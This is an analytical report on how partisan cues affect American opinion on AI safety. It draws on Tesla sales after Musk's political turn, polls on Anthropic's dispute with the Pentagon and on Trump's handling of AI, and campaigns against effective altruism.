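A cheaper version could reuse Toscano and Stone's five quotations and, for each one, show the author's name to a random half of respondents. With about 6,200 respondents, as in their survey, each half would have about 3,100 people. That would measure the effect of each name on agreement to within about 2.5 points overall, or 3.5 points within each party if the sample were evenly split. It wouldn't show whether the words themselves had changed anyone's mind, because everyone would read the quotations.

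## Polls and sales records after public figures took sides

No large experiment has put famous names on a warning about extinction, so the next best evidence comes from public figures who took sides. The best-measured case is Elon Musk, who runs the electric carmaker Tesla. American states record every new car, so researchers can see both what people told pollsters and what they bought after he became a partisan figure.

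In October 2022, Musk bought Twitter, where he laid off many employees and relaxed the rules on far-right posts. He spent about $300 million on Republican candidates in the 2024 election and led the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting project. In NBC polls, the share of Democrats with a negative view of him rose from 28% in August 2021 to 92% in March 2025, while the share of Republicans with a positive view rose from 30% to 75%.

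### A million missing Teslas

Tesla's American sales levelled off after mid-2022, but ageing models or improving competitors could explain that. To isolate the effect of Musk's politics, *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) matched each county's monthly registrations of new electric and hybrid cars from March 2020 to April 2025 with its share of Democratic voters. If Musk's politics put Democrats off, Tesla should have lost the most sales in heavily Democratic counties.

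This method, called difference-in-differences, relies on the usual assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. That assumption failed here because Tesla's sales had been growing faster in Democratic counties before October 2022, so Gillingham and colleagues needed a way to adjust for the faster growth.

One solution was to assume that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line. The table compares a hypothetical county where everyone votes Democratic with one where everyone votes Republican. It shows how much the difference between their monthly car sales, per 10,000 registered vehicles, changed each month.

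| Monthly change in the Democratic county's lead | Tesla | Other electric and hybrid cars |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | +0.15 | +0.17 |
| After October 2022 | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Difference | −0.20 | +0.19 |

The difference of 0.2 cars accumulated, so after thirty months, monthly Tesla sales in the all-Democratic county were nearly 6 per 10,000 vehicles below the old trend. In a county with 500,000 vehicles and 60% Democratic voters, the loss would be about 175 Teslas a month. Other electric and hybrid cars gained almost exactly as many sales as Tesla lost.

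For their second solution, Gillingham and colleagues subtracted rivals' sales from Tesla's in each county, so that a general rise in Democrats' enthusiasm for electric cars would cancel out. They halved the result because a Democrat who buys a rival's car instead of a Tesla changes the difference by two, with Tesla losing a sale and the rival gaining one. On this measure, Democratic and Republican counties had moved roughly in parallel before October 2022, which makes the comparison more credible.

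The two methods produced similar estimates. Without Musk's partisan activities, Tesla would have sold 1 million to 1.26 million more cars in the United States from October 2022 to April 2025, or 67 to 83% more than it did. The sales that rivals gained as a result made up 17 to 22% of the electric and hybrid cars they sold. The effect grew over time, and by early 2025 Tesla's monthly sales would have been about 150% higher without it.

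Both methods would overstate Musk's effect if something else turned Democrats away from Tesla in particular after 2022, such as new models from rivals that appealed mainly to Democrats. But the timing fits Musk's politics well, since the decline appears to have sped up in late 2024, when he became closely linked to Trump's campaign.

### Republicans liked Musk more but didn't buy his cars

A comparison of counties measures only the difference between the two parties' reactions, so, like a partisan gap, it can't show how the total changed. If Musk had attracted one Republican buyer for every Democratic buyer he drove away, the comparison would have shown a large effect even though Tesla's total sales hadn't changed.

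To estimate the total loss in sales from the gap, Gillingham and colleagues assumed that Republicans didn't react. Sales and polling data support this assumption. Tesla's sales in strongly Republican counties kept growing at their earlier slow rate. In a YouGov poll from March 2025, 71% of Democratic voters said Musk was at least part of the reason they didn't have or want a Tesla, and 2% said he was a reason they did. Among Republican voters, 7% said he put them off and 3% said he attracted them. Allowing for a Republican reaction of this size would change the estimated loss by less than a tenth.

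Musk's popularity among Republicans more than doubled, but this barely helped Tesla, which lost a great many sales because Democrats disliked him. Separate surveys by Flores and colleagues, summarised by Gillingham and colleagues, found the same imbalance in what people said they intended to buy. Flores and colleagues explain it with psychological research in which people rejected something for one disliked feature more readily than they chose it for one liked feature. The disliked feature was Musk for many Democrats and the electric car itself for many Republicans. If this holds for policies too, an AI law championed by someone Republicans admire may gain little support from Republicans who already dislike regulation, and still lose support among Democrats.

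Other business leaders have had much smaller effects. *Political Identity and Consumer Behaviour* (Buggle, Butschek and Tenschert, 2026) cites research on a food company whose sales rose temporarily in Republican counties after its chief executive endorsed Trump. The boycott against the company had little effect. Musk did more, for longer, and he sells cars, which people park in front of their homes, so his case is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

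### Did the cause suffer, or only the brand?

The Tesla brand served the cause of replacing petrol cars with electric ones. In the American result, people who gave up on Tesla bought about the same number of other electric and hybrid cars. This is only partly reassuring for the cause, because that category includes ordinary hybrids, which run on petrol.

In California, Gillingham and colleagues counted only cars that qualify under the state's zero-emission vehicle rules, which cover electric cars and some plug-in hybrids. Sales of other qualifying cars didn't rise as Tesla's fell, so former Tesla customers apparently turned to cars such as conventional hybrids. Without Musk's politics, California would have been on track to meet its 2026 target. It was about 28,000 cars short of the necessary pace in early 2025, and the estimated loss in sales was roughly 140,000. California provides much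 less data than the whole country, and within the margin of error, perhaps a quarter of the lost buyers could have chosen another qualifying car. But even if four in five had done so, the remaining loss would have been about as large as the shortfall.

Germany is a cleaner test because Musk had no role in its government. In December 2024, he endorsed the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), writing "Only the AfD can save Germany". Google searches in Germany that linked him to the party jumped within weeks, whereas his support for Trump earlier that year had caused no comparable rise. Buggle and colleagues compared new car registrations across Germany's 400 districts before and after the endorsement. Until then, Tesla's sales had followed parallel trends in districts with high and low AfD support.

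After the endorsement, Tesla's sales in the quarter of districts where the AfD was strongest rose by 30% relative to the others. That is only about two extra cars per district per month, and much of the difference could reflect falling sales elsewhere, since Tesla's sales fell across Germany as a whole. To estimate the total loss, Buggle and colleagues combined other electric brands into a "synthetic" Tesla whose earlier sales resembled the real one's. In the first half of 2025, Tesla sold about 13,000 fewer cars than the synthetic Tesla. If every lost customer bought one of the other brands, this comparison counts each loss twice, and the true figure is about 6,500.

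Buggle and colleagues found no measurable switch to other electric cars, even in districts where the Green Party was strong. This may mean that Musk's endorsement reduced the number of electric cars on German roads. But the estimated loss was only three to five Teslas per district per month, and if those buyers had spread across the other brands, the increase would have been easy to miss.

Neither study measured what people thought of electric cars. A Californian who buys a hybrid because no other electric car suits them may care about the climate as much as before. The sales data therefore suggest that a disliked public figure can set back a cause's practical goals, but they don't show whether he makes anyone stop believing in it.

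Tesla's sales are an even weaker guide to opinion on AI risk. Buying a Tesla gives money to Musk's company, and neighbours may take the car as a political statement. Telling a pollster that AI needs safety rules is private and funds no one, so a person who dislikes a particular campaigner has less reason to change the answer. Musk also offended Democrats, who made up a disproportionate share of Tesla's customers, whereas support for AI safety rules is spread across both parties.

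In the German data, owners in left-leaning districts were no more likely than others to put their used Teslas up for sale. Buggle and colleagues suggest that selling a car is more expensive and more trouble than not buying one. This result may carry over better, and by analogy a disliked champion might deter new supporters of a cause without driving out those who have already put years into it. Nobody has tested this for AI safety, though Musk would be an obvious test case, since he has warned about AI for more than a decade.

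### Anthropic against the Pentagon

A dispute in early 2026 brought partisanship much closer to AI safety. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline to allow broader access or lose a $200 million contract. The company kept its restrictions. By early March the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic then sued.

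Two pollsters asked about the conflict. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports a 25 February survey of 1,976 adults, which a technology policy think tank commissioned. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports an 8–12 March survey of 1,541 registered voters. The table orders their questions by partisan gap.

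| What respondents said | Pollster | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision to use lethal force | Morning Consult | 81% | 81% | 0 |
| Technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on how their products are used | Morning Consult | 73% | 65% | 8 |
| AI companies should be allowed to restrict military and other uses | Morning Consult | 58% | 43% | 15 |
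| Penalising Anthropic is government overreach (people aware of the dispute) | Morning Consult | 57% | 39% | 18 |
| Oppose emergency laws to make AI companies comply | Morning Consult | 57% | 29% | 28 |
| Side with Anthropic rather than Hegseth | Change Research | 78% | 14% | 64 |

Republicans and Democrats agreed completely on human control of lethal force, which is close to one of the two conditions Anthropic was defending. Yet when Change Research described the dispute as between Anthropic and Hegseth, 14% of Republicans sided with Anthropic and 62% with Hegseth. Among Democrats, 4% sided with Hegseth.

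The two polls weren't an experiment, so they can't show how much of the almost 50-point increase in the gap was due to Hegseth's name. One sampled adults and the other registered voters, and in the two weeks between them the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic and Anthropic sued. Change Research also told people that Hegseth believed companies had a duty to support national defense without conditions, which gave Republicans an argument as well as a cue. One Trump voter objected that Anthropic had taken $200 million of public money and couldn't then dictate how the government used its product. That person may have held the same view whoever was defense secretary.

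The gap on emergency laws was 28 points, nearly twice the gap on whether companies may restrict use, even though the question named no politician. People probably pictured the Trump administration using the laws. Even so, sampling error is far too small to explain the jump to 64 points. The result is suggestive evidence that people who share a principle will divide over it when they have to choose between a company and a member of the president's cabinet.

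Anthropic's name seems to have mattered less, since the gap between the parties was 18 points on penalising Anthropic and 15 on the general right of companies to restrict use. However, the party figures on penalties cover only people who were aware of the dispute, and they may follow politics more closely than most. Among all adults, 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute and 12% had heard a lot, so many of the people who took sides in Change Research's poll may have first learned about it from the question.

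When Change Research asked about AI rules in general a month later, it found Republicans much less hostile to limits. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), it reported that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even if it meant losing the lead to China. Their support for Hegseth hadn't turned them against regulation altogether. To measure how much his name mattered, a pollster could tell half the respondents that "Secretary Hegseth" wants unconditional access and give the other half the same sentence about "the military".

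### Safety first, and approval of Trump

Trump gave Republicans a much stronger cue in September 2026. After the heads of AI companies spent a weekend asking his administration for regulation, he called their warnings a "HOAX" and wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (Zapler, 2026, *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism*).

A poll of 1,007 likely voters began the next day. The results sheet, *Trump and AI* (2026), doesn't name the pollster or the funder. Its layout and method note are nearly the same as those of the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), but they also match *AI Principles* (2026), which carries the initials of the Future of Life Institute. Both groups campaign on AI risk. Because the pollster can't be identified from the format, the figures deserve less weight than those from a named organisation.

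| Response | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put safety before innovation in AI | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 36 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of his job | 4% | 77% | 73 |

These are different questions, so the larger gap in the second row doesn't show that Trump's name changed anyone's view of AI policy. Approval of a president's record combines loyalty, opinions of everything else he has done, and whatever people know about the policy. A Republican can want safety first and believe that Trump does too: 28% of Republicans thought he put safety first, 42% thought he put innovation first, and the rest weren't sure.

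The most informative result may be that 42% of Republicans weren't sure whether they approved of Trump's handling of AI, though all of them had an opinion of his overall performance. Only 18% disapproved of his AI policy, so at least 55% put safety first without disapproving of what he was doing, even though he had dismissed the danger. A politician who wanted them to choose between Trump and safety rules would be taking a considerable risk, if the Anthropic dispute is any guide.

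Named pollsters found overall ratings similar to the unnamed pollster's, which were 52% negative and 19% positive. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), published on the day of the hoax remark, found that 57% of Americans thought Trump had handled AI poorly, up 7 points since March, and 23% thought he had handled it well. In November, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 56% of registered voters disapproved of his handling of AI and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The similarity makes the unnamed pollster's overall figures more believable, but not necessarily its figures for each party.

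If Republicans simply followed Trump on AI, as many did on other policies in Barber and Pope's experiments, a larger share should have put innovation first. But few people will tell a pollster they don't want safety, and Trump had attacked the people giving the warnings rather than safety itself. Many Republicans also may not have heard about his remarks within two days.

Trump's name could also help safety policies. In *National Tracking Poll* (2026), sponsored by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Morning Consult told 750 Republican voters that Trump was considering a plan for the government to test advanced AI systems for national security risks before their release. Of these, 47% strongly supported the plan and 30% somewhat supported it. No respondents saw a version without Trump's name, so it's impossible to say how much of the 77% support was due to him.

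### Companies and regulators change sides

Opinions of AI companies have also become more partisan. Each year, Axios and the Harris Poll publish reputation scores for the 100 companies that Americans notice most. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* reports that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic was the exception among AI firms, with a gap of 1 point. It ranked 15th, while OpenAI ranked 68th.

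These are points on a reputation scale, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages in the tables above. The samples are also small. About 325 people familiar with each company rated it (The Harris Poll, 2026). If about 120 of them belonged to each party and their scores typically varied by 20 points, the margin of error for a gap would be about 5 points. The change in OpenAI's gap would then be too large to be chance, but Anthropic's true gap could be several points in either direction.

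People gave these ratings between 13 February and 3 March 2026, so many of them came before the Pentagon dispute reached its height. Anthropic's small gap is therefore a poor guide to how the parties saw it afterwards, but it suggests that the company wasn't already a partisan symbol to most people when Hegseth attacked it. If so, the 64-point gap in Change Research's poll came more from the conflict than from existing dislike of Anthropic.

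OpenAI's gap widened, as did the gaps for companies with other leaders. To explain the shift, the Harris Poll points to Trump's embrace of the whole industry and to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated wealth. Sam Altman's appearance beside Trump and donation to his inauguration may have contributed to OpenAI's gap, but it's impossible to tell how much from a shift across so many companies.

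Views of the government shifted even further. The table gives the share of Americans with little or no confidence in each group, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Democrats, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 54% | 61% | 74% |
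| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 59% | 53% | 65% |

In 2024, under President Biden, Republicans were more doubtful than Democrats about government regulation by 16 points. By February 2026, Democrats were more doubtful by 13 points. Pew Research Center's March 2025 survey had already found Republicans more trusting than Democrats, so the parties had changed places well before Hegseth's ultimatum or Trump's hoax remark. The change of president is again the simplest explanation.

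Someone who judges the government by its president could want strict AI rules under either party and still doubt that a president from the other party would enforce them properly. Falling confidence in regulators therefore isn't evidence of falling support for regulation. Democrats lost confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI but remained the party more in favour of regulating it.

Confidence in companies changed in the same direction but by less than half as much, even though the overall figure stayed at 59%. Unlike the government, the companies had not come under new control. The shift may reflect their leaders' closeness to Trump, or people who trust an administration may also trust the industry it praises.

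### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Polls differ on which party voters trust more on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, describes a New York Times/Siena poll in which 42% trusted Republicans more and 40% trusted Democrats more. AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led, though the lead was within the margin of error. A week later, in *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, Rasmussen Reports announced that Democrats had a "significant advantage" on AI, based on interviews with 1,074 likely voters.

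Trump made his hoax remark between, or very nearly between, the two sets of interviews, and it may have reduced support for his party somewhat. But polls had disagreed before then, and the answer options seem to explain part of the disagreement.

| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Chose either party |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC, March 2026, in The Washington Times (2026) | 19% | 20% | 39% |
| Fox News (2026), April 2026 | 51% | 46% | 97% |
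| New York Times/Siena, September 2026, in Rothschild | 40% | 42% | 82% |

In NBC's poll, fewer than four in ten voters picked a party, and 24% saw little difference between the parties. In the Fox News poll, almost everyone picked one. Many of them would presumably have picked neither in NBC's poll, so a lead among these people may reflect a general party preference or a guess. In October, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found a small Democratic lead and many people who trusted neither party or weren't sure.

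The Siena poll's result also depends on the ages of its respondents. Republicans led by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30. If the pollster had shifted 5% of its sample from the middle-aged group to the under-30 group, the overall Republican lead would have disappeared.

Rothschild attributes the close result to both parties' shifting positions. Trump wanted to build AI as fast as possible, while other Republicans were more cautious. Democrats agreed that the issue was urgent but not on what to do. In Zaller's terms, neither party had given voters a consistent message. Such voters can't easily guess which party is behind an AI bill, so they may infer a good deal from its first prominent sponsors.

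## How effective altruism and AI safety became political targets

Voters who can't tell which party is behind an AI bill may look at who pays for the campaign. Effective altruists have funded and staffed much of the work on AI safety, and opponents of regulation have tried to use the movement's name to discredit that work.

### The donors

*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Some effective altruists later decided that preventing catastrophes mattered more than short-term causes, and many took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

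Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, became one of the movement's biggest donors. According to New Humanist, he and his wife have given over $1 billion to causes linked to effective altruism through Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic, so he was funding both an AI company and groups that want governments to regulate such companies. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

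Sam Bankman-Fried was a physics student when MacAskill met him in 2012 and persuaded him to earn a fortune and give it away. He built the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his wealth peaked at an estimated $26.5 billion.

Sam Bankman-Fried's money aroused suspicion even before FTX failed. In 2022, a political action committee he had set up spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate in Oregon who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) quotes one constituent who called Flynn "Mr. Creepy Funds" and mentions another who thought he was a Russian bot. Flynn's critics could distrust a stranger with so much outside money even if they had never heard of effective altruism. He lost the primary.

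FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. In 2023, journalists began to examine effective altruism's influence on AI policy in Washington. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* describes two complaints. One was that the movement's funders in the tech industry were using safety rules to protect leading AI companies from competition. The other came particularly from Black lawmakers, who worried about the harm that existing AI systems do to marginalised communities and were wary of a mostly white and privileged movement. The sceptics at this stage included Democrats such as Senator Cory Booker, who said that the field did not often select "for diversity of America".

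### A "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's chief adviser on AI, made the movement a target of the administration. In October 2025, he accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Regulatory capture means companies bending rules to their own advantage. The argument is plausible in outline, because a large company can afford tests, audits and lawyers more easily than a small rival can.

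The next month, Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium. She traced much of their money, more than $1 billion in total, to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and Skype's Jaan Tallinn. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

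The critics are right that the money is concentrated. In the reply Roytburg quotes, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson defended its grants as "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and didn't dispute the sums. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* counts $1.25 billion from six grantmakers aligned with the movement in 2025, though that presumably includes money for causes other than AI.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that a risk doesn't become less real because some rich people believe in it. That is true, but rich people can affect which risks everyone else hears about. His stronger reply was that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, while the donors worry about extinction. The polls described earlier support this. A campaign about extinction doesn't easily explain why the public worries more about jobs, though it may have added to the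 fear of losing control.

The comparison with China is weak evidence for Sacks's claim, because the two countries differ in far more than philanthropic spending on AI safety. He would need to show that opinion changed only where the funded messages went.

Albergotti thought that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were sincere, though sincere people can also have commercial interests. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator, agreed that Anthropic's employees were truly worried. He thought this made the company hypocritical, because its decision to build AI made it seem acceptable for anyone to do so. Anthropic's later decision to risk its Pentagon contract is some evidence against a purely commercial motive, although a reputation for principle can also attract customers.

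Hanson told Politico that many effective altruists think the world is safer with fewer AI companies under closer watch, so they aren't eager to make the industry less concentrated. Someone who fears monopoly more than runaway AI can reasonably object to that, even if every effective altruist is honest about their motives.

Sacks and his critics disagreed less about the danger of AI than the insults suggest. *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, a hostile review of the podcast he co-hosts, acknowledges that the speakers repeatedly agreed existential risk from AI is real.

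### Humans First

If conservatives distrusted effective altruists, campaigners could look for conservative messengers. Joe Allen, a former editor on Steve Bannon's *War Room*, discussed the idea with the leaders of CAIS in 2025. In January 2026, two CAIS employees incorporated the organisation that became Humans First. CAIS lent it money, and it launched publicly in March. It had a left-wing coalition led by a progressive organiser and a right-wing one led by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise the rally that preceded the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

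Sacks dismissed the group as "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language", according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* included the same phrase and called Humans First "astroturf", meaning a fake grassroots movement. Dossier argued that effective altruists needed a disguise because their donors were Bay Area progressives and half the electorate viewed their institutions "with deep suspicion".

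The critics had good reason to ask about the origins of Humans First. Employees of a nonprofit funded by effective altruists did set it up. Kremer told Transformer that the group hadn't repaid the loan, but she wouldn't say how large the loan was, and the group didn't answer a question about other funders. Kremer said she hadn't known what effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier.

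But the people who came to Humans First's protests were real. At one in New Jersey, Transformer's reporter met Democrats, Republicans and people unhappy with both parties, who wanted to stop a local data centre. Most knew little about the group beyond its name. The local organiser had received emails from progressives who worried that it was too conservative. She learned about Kremer's role in the January 6 rally from a journalist that day. The protesters don't seem to have discussed effective altruism.

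The criticism mattered more in Washington. Transformer found it mainly on X and in private conversations there, but concluded that it had played a significant role in the group's decision in April to become purely conservative. Kremer gave a more practical reason, saying her supporters wouldn't trust a group formally tied to people who had wanted Kamala Harris as president. Allen, who wanted to stay nonpartisan, left, so the criticism may have helped split the group's leadership even though few of its supporters had heard it.

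The change didn't satisfy its opponents. Nathan Leamer, who helps lead the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors, compared Kremer to the general who led the storming of the Bastille. Writing for MAGA readers in the Washington Times, Kremer (2026) had already attacked "Big AI billionaires" and told them that the movement was not for sale.

### Attacks from both directions

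By June 2026, Fortune was calling Sacks the "former AI czar", but others in the administration continued the attack. In September, the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini explains that the movement's demographics make it an easy target. In a 2024 survey of its members, 70% leaned left, 69% were male and 75% were white. She also suggests that anti-AI sentiment grew after the attacks, but cites only one poll.

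Critics were still invoking Bankman-Fried almost four years after FTX collapsed. *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026) used his name against Anthropic, in which he had once invested. In October, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) described a "premeditated effort" by a network of political committees, charities and research groups to win public support for an AI slowdown.

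Other critics made almost the opposite complaint. Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Torres (2026) warned in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that the IPO would bring the movement billions of dollars. This complaint and the earlier one can both be partly true, because the movement includes campaigners for a slowdown as well as employees of AI companies. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes a debate among many factions rather than two sides.

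### Few people know the name

Surveys easily overstate how many people have heard of effective altruism, because the words are familiar and people guess. In one test, 8% of Americans claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term Rethink Priorities had invented. Rethink Priorities therefore asked people who said they recognised "effective altruism" to explain it. A permissive standard accepted answers that alluded to some of the movement's ideas, and a stringent one required a clear reference to a core idea or to people associated with the movement.

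The table combines *How many people have heard of effective altruism*, *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, and a later survey by Rethink Priorities.

| Survey of American adults | Claimed to have heard of it | Permissive standard | Stringent standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022, before FTX collapsed | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| February–April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | about 1% |

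The researchers added checks over time to catch answers copied from the internet, so the decline probably doesn't mean that people forgot the movement. But there is no sign that the scandal made effective altruism widely known. In 2023, 22% of respondents told YouGov they were familiar with it, though YouGov didn't use such checks.

In 2025, 65 to 70% of the few people who knew the movement viewed it positively, and 20 to 28% viewed it negatively. If 2% of adults know it and 28% of those dislike it, informed critics are about half a percent of the public. These opinion figures are uncertain because they come from only about 55 to 110 people, or 1 to 2% of a sample of 5,600. In *Pulse 2024*, the previous year's survey, just 51% of those who met the stringent standard were positive and 38% were negative.

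People who had heard of FTX rated effective altruism about one point lower than those who hadn't. The scandal may explain the gap, but people who had heard of FTX may also follow the news more closely and have heard other criticism of the movement.

When Rethink Priorities described effective altruism to people who hadn't heard of it, 57% responded positively and 7% negatively. Democrats were more positive than Republicans (67% to 50%), and approval had fallen slightly since 2024, most among Republicans. The description mentioned using evidence to do good, which is hard to dislike. Rethink Priorities also has a stake in the subject. Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research* records an $88,240 grant from Open Philanthropy to test how the public responds to the movement's branding. This is a reason to be cautious about the favourable ratings, but less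 so about the finding that hardly anyone knows the movement.

Only 4% of adults claimed to have heard of Open Philanthropy in early 2025, so Dossier's claim that half the electorate deeply distrusts effective altruist institutions can't have been true then. These surveys predate Sacks's attacks and the Pentagon's slogan, so more people may know of the movement now. Low awareness also doesn't refute Sacks's main charge, because a well-funded message can persuade people who never learn who paid for it.

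Opponents who want to use the association with voters must first explain it or find a better-known name. In the 2025 survey, 20% said they had heard of Bankman-Fried and 16% of FTX, though both figures were falling. This recognition may be why critics mention him so often. Flynn's race shows that voters can quickly learn about a candidate's backers when a lot of money arrives in one district. Nationally, the association has probably affected politicians, donors and journalists more than the public.

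### Four triggers

Politicians' reactions matter because voters later take cues from their positions. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how American state legislators approached AI before either party had a settled position. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2%.

When legislators had to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than easy to deal with. The parties disagreed more about remedies, with 67% of Democrats but 38% of Republicans preferring formal regulation to lighter oversight. They differed most on uses of AI connected to older disputes. For example, 51% of Democrats but 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits.

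With only about 43 Democrats in the sample, the survey could easily miss a gap of 15 points, so the lack of a significant difference isn't proof of agreement. The legislators who answered may also have been unusually interested in AI.

Jacobson and colleagues combined the survey with four case studies of state laws and identified four triggers that can turn a new issue partisan. The examples in the table come from the case studies.

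| Trigger | Example with support from both parties | Example that divided them |
|---|---|---|
| How people define the problem | Secret algorithms (Idaho, 2019) | Racial discrimination (Colorado, 2021) |
| Which policy tool they propose | Telling job applicants that AI will assess them (Illinois, 2019) | Making employers report applicants' race (Illinois, 2021) |
| Who takes part | Academics (Colorado, 2022) | Civil rights and consumer groups against insurers (Colorado, 2021) |
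| Which policy area the issue joins | Government use of technology (Idaho, 2019) | Insurance regulation (Colorado, 2021) |

Idaho's bill concerned software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. At first, it required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, so the Republican sponsor dropped the requirement and argued only that the public should be able to inspect the software. The bill then passed the Republican-dominated legislature unanimously.

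A trade group for companies that sell bail insurance helped to draft the rules. Those companies depend on defendants who would otherwise stay in jail, and the software threatened their business. The industry was clearly promoting its own interests, yet legislators of both parties voted for the rules, so a commercial motive doesn't necessarily turn an issue partisan.

The two Colorado cases come closest to a comparison of messengers. In 2021, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported a bill on AI in insurance, while ten insurance associations and others opposed it or demanded major changes. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. The next year, six academics supported restrictions on facial recognition, only two witnesses opposed them, and some Republicans voted in favour. In the survey, legislators from both parties also ranked academics second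 among seven groups to listen to on AI's ethical and social effects.

However, the second bill also concerned schools and the police instead of private insurers, and racial discrimination was only one of several problems under discussion. Any of these differences could explain the Republican votes. Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law between 2019 and 2022, none of which was about extinction. They warn that early agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus" in which Republicans accept a mild rule to avoid a stricter one, while Democrats treat it as a first step.

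### Wider coalitions

AI safety groups have tried to reach people who would never read a report by effective altruists. The Future of Life Institute, for example, funds online creators who make videos about AI. These creators already have their audiences' trust, but opponents can easily attack them for being paid. Robison's experiments on donors' influence suggest that such attacks could work.

Conservatives have also developed their own arguments. Allen objects to transhumanism, the belief that technology can overcome human limits, because it places human invention above God's creation. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes a leading MAGA figure who called the industry's work one of "the most blasphemous endeavors". Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected to a proposed federal ban on state AI rules because it would have undone a child protection law that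 Texas had just passed.

These messengers can reach the president. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) describes a May letter whose signers asked for government approval of potentially dangerous systems and attacked "unelected elites". Trump later signed a limited oversight order, and Kremer claimed it as a win. The administration had other reasons to act by then, so the order doesn't prove that the letter worked.

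Some campaigners have tried to avoid partisan cues by gathering signatures from both sides. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories included Bannon and Susan Rice, President Biden's former domestic policy adviser. According to Attack of the Fanboy, both also signed a later declaration that humans must stay in control of AI, as did the conservative commentator Glenn Beck and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader.

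A reader who sees Bannon's name next to Rice's can't easily tell which party is behind the statement. In Zaller's account, that removes one reason to reject it. But each reader also finds someone on the list to dislike, and in Musk's case dislike had more effect than admiration. Campaigners could find out which reaction is stronger by randomly assigning people to see the statement with only Bannon's name, only Rice's, both or neither. A broad list of signatories also favours less specific demands, because people who agree that humans should stay in control may disagree about licences or fines.

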